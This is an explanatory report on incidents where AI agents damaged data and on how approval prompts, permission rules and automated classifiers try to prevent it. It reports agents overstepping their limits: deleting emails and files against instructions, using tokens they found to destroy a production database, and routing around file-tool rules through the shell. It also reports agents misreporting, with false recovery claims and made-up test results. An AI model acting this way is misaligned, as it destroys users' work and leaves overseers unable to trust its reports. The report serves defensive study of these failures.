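In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her main email inbox. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini hosting it.

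The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was much larger, and LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* places the failure during "compaction", when the harness summarises a long conversation. If the summary dropped the instruction to wait, that would explain why the earlier test gave no warning, but a published log would be needed to confirm it. Whether or not this happened, the instruction was the only safeguard against the agent deleting the emails, since it already had the power to do so.

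In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had posted to public GitHub, the code-sharing site, against its instructions.

A case from September 2026 involved far more files, but the evidence for it is much weaker. A developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his files in 103 seconds, and later removed the post. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, he had given the agent eleven repair jobs on software for analysing stock-options data and told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The first ten jobs went well, and the last was to rebuild a "mirror", a test copy of the project.

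The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another place on the disk, in this case the live files. The existing build script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own cleanup script. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* explains that the script had some protection against following links, but not in folders nested further down. The script removed about 55,550 files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror.

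The deletion also reached the folder where Git, the version-control program, stores earlier versions of files. Git could still list thousands of file names but could no longer supply their contents. The developer admitted that he hadn't been properly using GitHub, where he could have kept another copy. Neither TechRadar article says which permission mode he was using. An approval prompt might not have helped much, since running a cleanup script on a test folder was close to what he had asked for, and the danger lay in where the folders pointed.

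### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

Several of these agents wrote apologies that became the best-known part of the story. When Crane asked why the volume was gone, the agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane describes this as "the agent on the record, in writing". Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked.

A model writes such a reply as it writes any other text, by continuing the conversation. In Crane's case, the conversation would have included the commands, the rules and a question from an angry user. An apologetic explanation that cites the rules is a likely continuation, whether or not it matches what led to the deletion. The model can reread its earlier output, including any reasoning it wrote at the time, but it has no other record of why it chose a particular command. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says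 an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to be skeptical of the details that came from the chatbot.

A confession can still help establish what happened, because investigators can check it against logs. The confession from Crane's agent is accurate on the central point, since Railway also found that the agent had called `volumeDelete`. But there is nothing to check its account of motives against. The agent may have made the guess about staging that it described, but an agent that had never considered the difference between staging and production could have produced the same sentence.

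These statements can be unreliable even on matters of fact. Replit's agent wrongly claimed that the data was beyond recovery, and a user who believed it might have given up. OpenClaw apologized to Yue and promised that "it won't happen again", as IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports, but a promise in a chat doesn't change the model or its access to the inbox.

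Confessions also draw attention to the model's behaviour and away from things people can inspect and repair. Grigorev's post-mortem is more useful than any of them because it traces the deletion to a particular file on a particular computer, and each of his repairs addresses a step that led to it.

### The cases compared

| Case | Access the agent held | Check that was absent | Damage | Recovery | Disputed or unknown |
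|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A Railway token for the whole account, found in an unrelated file | Confirmation or delay for deletions through the API | Production database gone, backups out of the customer's sight | Railway restored the data | How far customers could limit tokens; whether Cursor showed a prompt |
| SaaStr on Replit, July 2025 | The single database behind both the test and live versions | Any enforcement of the freeze | Records of 1,206 executives and over 1,196 companies | Lemkin rolled the database back | Why the agent ran the commands |
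| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | The engineer's own permissions, wider than Amazon expected | A second person's approval | About 13 hours' interruption in one region | Service resumed | User error or AI error; whether a second incident affected AWS |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Power to delete production through Terraform | Deletion protection; a manual check of what the command covered | Course platform, database and visible snapshots | AWS restored a snapshot after about 24 hours | Little; Grigorev accepts the blame |
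| Summer Yue's inbox, February 2026 | Power to delete email | Any enforcement of the instruction to wait | More than 200 emails | Not reported | Whether a summary dropped the instruction |
| The 48,218 files, September 2026 | The developer's own files | A barrier between the test copy and the live files | Project files and their Git history | None reported; no copy elsewhere | The whole account, which rests on a deleted post |

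## How common is such damage, and what causes it?

Researchers have collected several hundred public cases of agents causing damage, but nobody knows how common such damage is, because nobody knows how much work agents do without harm. The causes are easier to study. In many cases, a model chose a harmful action, and then the harness's rules or a human reviewer let it through.

### Cyera's 344 cases

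The larger of the two main collections comes from Cyera, a data-security company. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, the security press and practitioners' accounts. They cleaned and grouped the records with a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, then reviewed the results by hand.

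Cyera verified 344 cases as relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an autonomous system directly harmed a company's production systems with no attacker involved. The other 156 presumably involved an attacker or did no harm in production, but Cyera doesn't break them down.

Cyera sorts its cases into three types, with 59 cases of weak or bypassed access controls, 22 of exposed data or secrets, and 137 of "real-world damage". These add up to 218, which matches neither the 188 production cases nor the full 344. If the types cover only the production cases, Cyera must have counted some cases twice. If they cover all 344, at least 126 have no type. The 137 damage cases consist of 65 deletions, 30 service disruptions, 23 cases of hidden corruption and 19 of financial harm. A chart on the same page gives these figures as 69, 30, 29 and 10, which add up to 138.

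The collection also includes incidents that didn't involve agents with excessive permissions, such as robotaxis that froze in traffic and a Sears customer-service system whose records were publicly accessible. Three cases each describe an agent stuck in a loop that ran up a $47,000 bill, so one story may have been counted more than once. A longer version of the page by Halamish and Tokarev says PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although Railway had restored it. The figures give a rough idea of what goes wrong, but they don't support exact percentages.

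Halamish and Tokarev, writing for Cyera, say that requiring explicit approval for irreversible actions "covers most" of the 65 deletions. They also say that five controls together would have prevented most of the 344 cases: this approval requirement, limiting an agent to its user's permissions, enforcing policy at the moment of action, capping costs and call rates, and logging everything. They don't claim that approval alone would have prevented most cases. Stopping every deletion would have prevented 19% of the 344. Approval might also have stopped some of the financial losses, but Cyera doesn't estimate how many.

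The claim about deletions rests on the fact that, in almost all of them, a coding agent had access to a shell or a code repository and could run destructive commands without confirmation. Halamish and Tokarev infer that a confirmation step would have prevented the damage, but this assumes the person would have rejected the command. Grigorev, for example, saw that his agent was about to run `terraform destroy` and allowed it.

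Cyera found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. It attributes the rise to companies adopting autonomous coding tools and giving them more freedom. That is plausible, but public reports would also increase if more people used agents, or if users posted about their accidents more often.

### What went wrong in 290 file-damage reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller study that looks more closely at causes. It covers 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, which users file to report software faults. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a national database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They analysed 100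 reports by hand to define the labels, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a way to attack the agent, and 83 describe a flaw without showing that it hurt anyone.

| Where the failure occurred | Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (168 reports) | Wrong action | 130 | Deleting files that the user wanted archived |
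| | Instruction not followed | 56 | Acknowledging a rule, then ignoring it |
| | Prompt injection | 21 | Leaking secrets after reading a malicious web page |
| Harness (218 reports) | Failed guardrail | 147 | Reading a forbidden file through the shell instead of the file tool |
| | Rigid policy | 130 | Allowing every write in the project, including to files that hold credentials |
| User review (105 reports) | Automatic approval | 80 | Running in bypass mode |
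| | Uninformative prompt | 31 | Approving `python3 setup.py` without seeing what the script does |

The counts overlap because a report can have several causes. The totals for model, harness and user review add up to 491, so at least 101 of the 290 reports involve more than one of them. For example, a model might misunderstand a request in a session where the user had turned off approval prompts.

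In 76 of the 130 wrong actions, the model pursued the wrong goal; in 50 it went beyond the task, and in 27 it misused a tool. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` and erased the user's home directory, because the shell reads an unescaped tilde as the path to that directory. In 28 of the failures to follow instructions, the harness had dropped the instruction when it shortened the conversation. This is the suspected cause of Yue's deleted email. A better model alone wouldn't solve this, because the instruction would still be missing.

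In 77 of the harness failures, agents used the shell to get around rules that applied only to the built-in file tools. Another 52 involved filters that check the text of a command but not its effect. In 41 reports, the sandbox was too strict or too loose. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate work such as running tests, which led users to switch them off, and others left valuable files within the agent's reach.

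Problems with user review contributed to 105 reports, or 36%. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, approval prompts gave the user too little information to judge. Six reports had both problems. Zhong and colleagues give an example of a hard-to-read prompt from Codex. A user asked the agent to replace one word in one file, and the prompt displayed a chain of shell commands with part of the text cut off. It also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that rewrites files. Turning prompts back on would do little to address the 31 reports in which the prompts were inadequate.

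The high count of harness failures calls for some caution, because most of the reports come from GitHub issues, which people use to report product faults. The 83 reports of flaws without demonstrated harm probably raise the count further. Zhong and colleagues also use their findings to argue for a new kind of filesystem, which gives them some reason to emphasise the failures it would address. Still, they publish their definitions and subtotals, so their results are easier to check than Cyera's.

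Recovery also looks less likely in the study than in the best-known business cases. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks caused at least some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to undo. A likely reason is that a developer who loses files on a laptop has no hosting company with a hidden copy. Agents apologised, as one did to Crane, in only 21% of the cases where their reaction was known. In 68% they continued as if nothing had happened, and in 11% they gave a false account, such as made-up test results.

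### Four reasons an agent takes a dangerous action

Zhong and colleagues classify failures by where they occurred, while Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* classifies dangerous actions into four groups by why the agent took them.

An overeager agent understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would allow. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. In another, an agent tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes both to overeagerness, which it considers hard to catch because each step looks like sensible problem-solving.

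In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges how much its action will affect. It may think that a shared resource is only for testing, or that somebody else's branch of the code is its own. Anthropic doesn't label any case in the log an honest mistake, but one comes close. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a cluster, chose the one with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's, and tried to delete it.

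With prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a file or web page, and the agent follows them. A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own.

Anthropic reports specific examples of overeagerness and honest mistakes from internal testing, and it designed its automated approver mainly to catch these. It says it doesn't currently see misaligned models causing dangerous actions in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for misalignment. It gives no example of a real prompt injection from its log, but it considers the threat serious enough to need a separate defence. This account covers only one company's experience and dates from when Manual was still Claude Code's default mode. The 290 file reports also suggest that prompt injection is an uncommon cause. It was a cause in only 21 of them, and some of those were demonstrations by security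 researchers.

Overeagerness and honest mistakes can overlap. In one case, an agent deleted remote branches after misinterpreting an instruction. Anthropic counts this as overeagerness, but it could as easily have called it a mistake. The PocketOS deletion seems to fit both descriptions. The agent used a token it happened to find, which is one of Anthropic's examples of overeagerness. If its later explanation was true, it also wrongly believed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. The distinction still has some practical use, because better labels on production systems might prevent the mistaken belief but wouldn't stop an agent from using keys it was never given.

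### What the surveys measured

Surveys of companies produce far higher numbers than the public collections. According to AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), 88.4% of organisations had at least one agent-related security incident in the past year. AvePoint, which sells data-governance software, commissioned the study and ran it with Osterman Research, surveying 750 leaders responsible for information management, data security or AI programmes.

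AvePoint's executive summary doesn't define an incident. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that in 50.1% of cases an agent had exposed or stored confidential data. If storing data counts as an incident, an agent that saved a customer list in the wrong folder could be counted the same as one that deleted a database. In an article for security chiefs, AvePoint uses a stronger word, agent-related "breaches", and reports that 89.5% of organisations had a breach related to generative AI. That is so close to the figure for agents that some respondents may not have separated agents from other AI tools.

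Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 47% of respondents had a security incident involving an agent in the past year, compared with 88.4% in AvePoint's similar survey. It also reports that 53% of organisations had agents exceed their intended permissions. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, commissioned the survey. The gap between 47% and 88.4% is too wide to treat either number as an established rate. Both also count organisations with at least one incident, so a company with one minor incident counts the same as a company with fifty serious ones.

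Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) reports that fewer than one in five organisations detected their most recent case of an agent exceeding its authority as it happened. Inc. Russia describes this figure, 19% according to the identity-security company Delinea, as the share of companies that can detect such cases in real time, but a company with working detection could have missed its most recent case. About 51% said they check AI access against policy in real time, which is closer to a measure of capability but doesn't show that the checks work.

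Delinea (2026) surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 employees in eight countries, at organisations with at least 500 staff. It announced that 87% of organisations "saw" an AI tool access sensitive data beyond its scope in the past year, but Help Net Security uses the weaker wording that leaders "reported or suspected" such access. The question covered access to data that the task didn't require, so an agent that opened one unnecessary customer record would count, even if it changed nothing and nobody outside the company saw the data. Among organisations that had such a case, 55% took a day or longer to detect it.

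Results from Delinea's other research vary with the question asked. Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026), based on an earlier survey of 2,001 IT decision-makers, reports that many organisations had not yet had a security incident linked to weaknesses in how they manage AI identities. In October, Delinea announced that 84% of organisations using AI in critical business applications had an "AI-related issue" in the past year. These issues included actions that staff couldn't trace or explain. All three findings can be true, because an unexplained action or an unnecessary look at a file isn't necessarily a security incident.

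### Why nobody can calculate a rate

A failure rate for agents in general can't be calculated because two numbers are unavailable: how many harmful actions agents took, and how many actions they took or hours they ran in total.

The count of harmful actions is incomplete because people choose which accidents to report. A deleted production database makes a good story, but a company that finds and replaces a leaked key has little reason to tell anyone. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their collection favours dramatic cases and almost certainly undercounts those that leave no trace. Some victims don't know what happened. Among cases in the file study where the user's awareness was known, 8% involved a user who hadn't noticed the harm. Duplicate stories and unverifiable reports, however, may inflate the count.

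Total agent activity is even harder to establish. The companies that run the models may have usage records, but the public collections contain no matching count of harmless actions. Many customers couldn't supply one either. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that only 49% of organisations can audit every agent action, and that 70% let agents act without human sign-off.

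Cyera's data can't show how common such cases are because it doesn't include the total hours that agents ran. Even if its 188 production cases were complete, the rate would be about one every 5,300 hours if agents had run for one million hours in that period, or one every 5.3 million hours if they had run for one billion. Both totals are hypothetical.

For the same reason, the counts don't show which products are safer. The file study contains 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about Copilot, but the difference may reflect how many people use each product, what they use it for and where they report problems. Even a company with detailed logs has to count incidents and total use together to calculate a rate. Anthropic tested its automated approver on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and on 52 real overeager actions, but it gathered the two sets separately, so they don't show how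 often overeager actions occur.

Cyera, AvePoint, Delinea and Zenity also sell products meant to reduce the risks that they or their commissioned researchers measured. This gives them a reason to define an incident broadly and to lead with the highest percentage, though it doesn't make their figures false. A more useful figure would come from a company that logged every agent action over a fixed period, defined harm in advance and had an independent reviewer check a random sample for unreported damage.

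## Do people catch dangerous actions when they are asked to approve them?

People catch few dangerous actions when they face a long stream of approval prompts. In an Anthropic test with 1,053 people, participants approved roughly six in seven dangerous commands. People may do better with fewer prompts, each with a plain description of what will happen, but the evidence for that is weaker.

### What an approval rate can tell you

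In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August its figure was 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain the rise, and the users, the models and the kinds of prompt may all have changed between the two counts.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. If one prompt in a thousand were for a dangerous command, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, and a reviewer who never read anything would approve 100%. The 3% of prompts that Claude Code users reject could include every dangerous command or none of them.

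Anthropic contrasts that 3% with the 39% of whole plans that users reject when Claude presents them for approval. The gap suggests that people read plans, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A developer may reject one just because they would fix the bug another way. Developers seem to intervene mostly for reasons like that, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 203 of them. When asked why they intervened in an agent's work, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

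So the 39% doesn't measure how often people catch dangerous commands either. Measuring that requires showing people commands already known to be dangerous and counting how many they reject.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested this by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

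Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue may not explain all of it. Testers who clicked through quickly would have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may contain more people who never read closely. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group or how it chose the moment for the swap.

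Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Those numbers are enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, a person reviewing the commands that auto mode let through would have caught 6 of the 116 it missed, about 5%. Using both checks would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%).

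If the testers had been equally good at spotting every kind of command, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 that got past the model. They caught six, so those commands may also have been harder for people to recognise. Six is a small number to draw conclusions from, and Anthropic hasn't published the commands, so outsiders can't check what they had in common.

### How far the result carries

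It is hard to say whether the 13.6% would be higher or lower among developers at work. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and a developer whose company depends on the database might read a prompt more carefully than someone paid to finish an artificial coding task. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and real developers have deadlines.

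It is also unclear how much the testers knew about software. Anthropic's article calls them "paid professional testers", but its chart caption, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, calls them paid developers. Their knowledge matters because someone who doesn't know what a command does can read the whole prompt and still approve it.

The experiment leaves out false blocks, so a check that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked in these sessions. Anthropic also sells auto mode, and it published the study in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default.

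Even so, these problems would have to be very large to reverse the gap between 13.6% and 89%. Willison, who is sceptical of some of Anthropic's other safety claims, accepted that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour. He also pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run, and said he would rather find ways to run agents without access to data or tools that can cause harm.

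### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to having their data used for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file would score 0, deleting rows from a production database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10.

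Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic says auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level it tested.

Both figures cover only sessions that the pipeline flagged, so neither is a rate for ordinary use. Anthropic doesn't explain what causes a flag, and this could affect the comparison. If an attempt blocked by auto mode was enough to flag a session, the auto mode group would contain more sessions in which nothing bad happened, and that alone would lower its percentage.

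The users also chose their own modes. Some people go back to manual approval for their riskiest work, as Chad Kunsman does at Gusto when a session touches production infrastructure. Manual sessions would then contain more serious accidents even if people reviewed actions well. A harmful command in a manual session may also have matched a broad allow-rule, which auto mode ignores, and run without anyone being asked to approve it.

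Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions or say whether people checked the model's grades. The comparison supports the same conclusion as the experiment, but it is weaker evidence about human attention because it can't separate prompts that people approved too quickly from actions they never saw.

In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. In August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its finding that people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands comes from testers who answered many prompts in a row. An engineer checking a single production change would probably do better, but the experiment didn't test how much.

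### Careful developers also approve without looking

Developers who review code carefully do not appear to be much more careful about approving agent actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, which is independent of Anthropic, 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

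Code review can't make up for this, because some actions never show up in the code. An agent may read a secret key or delete a table and then submit code with nothing wrong in it. Respondents approved access to the internet, outside services or connected tools without close review more often than any other type of action (36%). Even for reading secrets and other sensitive files, the figure was 21%.

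Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also answer more prompts. Developers working on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

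Volunteers, recruited mostly through LinkedIn and the survey platform Prolific, reported these habits themselves. The researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions and discarded most of the rest because people had finished too fast. Still, the results make it doubtful that warnings or training alone would fix the problem, since 62% of respondents were already very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands.

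Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed in each file, less often let through four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. It is also possible that people who read diffs are more thorough in general.

### Prompts that show effects

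Most approval prompts show a command and leave the reader to work out what it will do, a weakness that Zhong and colleagues also found in their reports of file damage. Sometimes the command alone isn't enough to tell. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a common way to remove old build files and recompile a program. What `clean` deletes depends on the project's Makefile. It removes only the build folder in one project, but the source code and Git history in another. The user's request and the approval prompt would be the same in both cases.

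Their remedy, a system called Caper, runs the command before anyone decides on it:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the isolated container the agent is working in.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, and records which files the command changed, which protected files it read and which addresses it tried to contact.
3. It condenses the record, often tens of kilobytes, into a report of a few kilobytes.
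4. An approver compares the report with the user's task. If it allows the command, the changes stay. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command called a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. With Caper, the damage went through in 7.8% of the tasks, compared with at least 35.3% for each of six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The approver was a model, so the tests show that the extra information helps a reviewer who uses it, but not whether a tired person would read the report.

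The method also works only for effects inside the container. With the network off, a trial run of the PocketOS agent's deletion request would have recorded an attempt to contact Railway, but not the loss of the database. For actions like that, the outside service would have to supply the preview.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show an action's consequences and whether it can be undone. They also want software to distinguish what the agent is technically allowed to do from what the user meant it to do. Alexey Grigorev let his agent run `terraform destroy`. Such a prompt would have named the course platform's database and its snapshots and warned that Terraform couldn't bring them back. He had asked the agent to remove duplicates, so seeing the database's name might have been enough to stop him.

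Their last recommendation is about how users reject commands. A user who rejects a command may object to that one command or to the whole approach, and most prompts don't distinguish between the two. If somebody refuses `rm -rf data` because the folder matters, an agent that takes this as an objection to `rm` may try to delete the same folder with a Python script. Separate buttons for "not this command" and "don't delete this folder" would leave the agent less to guess.

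Reviewing a plan can let the user settle the approach earlier, while they are still thinking about the task and have only one thing to read. But a plan describes what the agent intends, and the agent learns new facts as it works. Grigorev supplied the old state file halfway through, so his agent had no reason to plan for it. Approving a plan therefore can't replace a check on a later irreversible step. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code.

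### Rules that people write in advance

Another way to reduce prompts is to let people set permissions before the agent starts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 necessary for its tasks and seven that went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading the user's private messages.

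One group approved or denied each action. In the second group, a model let 8 actions through and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 unrequested ones. The third group first set four rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote own rules |
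|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and writing rules (seconds) | 142.1 | 120.0 | 128.8 |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group asked to approve each action individually. It was also lower than the second group's, but that difference wasn't reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules didn't reliably save time either, because writing them used up part of the time saved by having fewer prompts.

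The rules failed mainly because most of them put off the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 people chose it for all four of theirs. They then had to decide during the day, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 had run automatically under an "allow" rule.

One possible explanation is that the categories were too broad. A "never" rule for spending would also have blocked the airport ride the user needed. But this doesn't explain the choices about private information, where both actions in the simulation were unrequested, so "never" would have blocked nothing the user had requested. Twenty-three people still chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". Choosing "ask" was reasonable because they couldn't know what requests were coming, but it gave them little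 protection. Participants approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were prompted about, and 17 of the 23 who saw the prompt to let the assistant read their private messages agreed.

Before the simulation, Yan asked participants how they would want the assistant to handle similar cases. In 56 instances, someone who had answered "never" was later prompted to approve the action. Participants approved the action in 24 of them. The study doesn't show why, and some may have had good reasons to change their minds. Participants in all three groups felt strongly in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how much protection they had.

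The group asked to approve every action blocked nearly 60% of the unrequested ones, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Yan's prompts used everyday language and gave the amount, the recipient or the data involved. There were also only 18 of them, and more than a third were for something the user hadn't requested, so people who looked for problems kept finding them. Any of these differences could explain the better results, but the two studies can't show which one does because their participants and actions were so different. Whether to buy a lounge pass, for example, depends more on personal taste than whether to delete a database.

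Yan's participants had no real money or messages at stake, and the study took them about 11 minutes on average. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment ended, although the result was similar without them.

Yan suggests that software should show people which actions will trigger prompts before they choose "ask". It could also propose narrower rules based on past answers, such as allowing messages to one colleague while still asking before messaging strangers. Yan would have the user confirm each of these rules, which helps only if they read it. For reversible actions, the software could start a short countdown during which the user can cancel, and offer an undo afterwards.

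### Whether a person has to be involved

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue that people must take part in these decisions, but current ways of involving them are badly designed. They reviewed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. Fifteen of the products asked people to approve actions while the agent worked. By their count, none used a model to check each action against the user's original request, although several research papers proposed it.

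Their best argument is that some of the necessary information exists only in the user's head. If a developer writes "clean up old branches", the agent can't tell whether this includes the branches colleagues are using. A more capable model would still have to guess. They add that a model guarding another model can be attacked in the same way, for example through prompt injection.

The paper also cites industry practice, but this part of its argument quickly became outdated. It states that no deployed system trusts a model alone to judge whether an action is safe. Anthropic had already described auto mode in March, and made it the default for most Claude Code plans in August. The statement may still be true on a strict reading, because auto mode obeys the user's deny-rules and falls back to manual approval after repeated blocks. But the argument depends on companies converging on human approval,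 and they no longer are.

Another difficulty is that Wang and colleagues treat an approval as a direct expression of what the user wants, which is only sometimes true. A user who approves the fiftieth prompt may just want to get on with the work, and Yan's participants approved things they had earlier said should never happen. In the case of the old branches, a question at the start ("only yours, or everyone's?") would work better than a prompt that displays the finished command. Wang and colleagues propose something close to this, with software that looks for ambiguities in the task and raises them during planning.

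Their other main proposal is risk-adaptive approval, in which harmless actions run immediately and a person reviews only the risky ones. This would leave far fewer prompts, and people might read them. But it depends on a filter sorting the actions correctly, because a dangerous command misclassified as harmless would run without review. If auto mode had been the filter in Anthropic's experiment, 116 dangerous commands would have run without review.

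## How do automated approvers decide what an agent may do?

Claude Code and Codex both decide most tool calls with fixed rules. They leave the rest to an automated approver, a second model that mainly compares the action with what the user asked for. In Claude Code's auto mode, the approver reviews most commands that can change something, while in Codex's Auto-review it reviews only the agent's requests to go beyond its sandbox.

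### The order of checks in auto mode

Anthropic calls its approver a classifier, because it sorts actions into those that may run and those that may not. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the documentation for recent versions, gives the order in which Claude Code handles a tool call. The first step that applies settles the matter:

1. The harness applies the user's own deny-rules, ask-rules and allow-rules.
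2. The harness allows actions that only read, and file edits inside the working folder.
3. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands that change something, web requests, calls to outside services and edits outside the folder.

When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends broad allow-rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, because they would let the commands that can do the most damage bypass the classifier. Narrow rules such as `Bash(npm test)` stay in force, and the broad ones return when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic admits that its list of rules to suspend will always be incomplete.

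Edits inside the working folder skip the classifier because the user can check them later in version control, and because reviewing every edit would slow ordinary coding. Edits to protected files, which could change how the machine or the agent behaves afterwards, go to the classifier even if an allow-rule covers them. For example, a line added to `.bashrc` runs whenever the user opens a new terminal.

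An agent can write a destructive script into the project folder without review, but running the script is a shell command, so it goes to the classifier. The classifier is instructed to judge what the script does. It is also instructed to treat several commands joined together as one action, so that a harmless first command can't hide a harmful second one.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter reads the session and the proposed action and answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. The action runs unless the filter flags it, in which case the model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Reasoning this carefully about every command would be slow and expensive, while the filter alone would block about one in twelve harmless calls. However, the second stage also allows some dangerous actions that the filter had caught.

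A few deletions go to a person instead. For example, the harness treats `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` as a threat to a critical folder because `DIR` could be empty. In the terminal, the user gets a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, Claude Code refuses the command and the agent carries on with something else. The harness recognises only certain forms of `rm` and `rmdir`, and Anthropic warns that it can miss some.

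### What the classifier blocks

The classifier starts from a trust boundary, which defines where the agent may send data. By default, the boundary includes only the working folder and the remote repositories connected to it when the session began. Any remote the agent adds during the session is untrusted. A company's other repositories, storage and internal services also count as external until somebody lists them as trusted.

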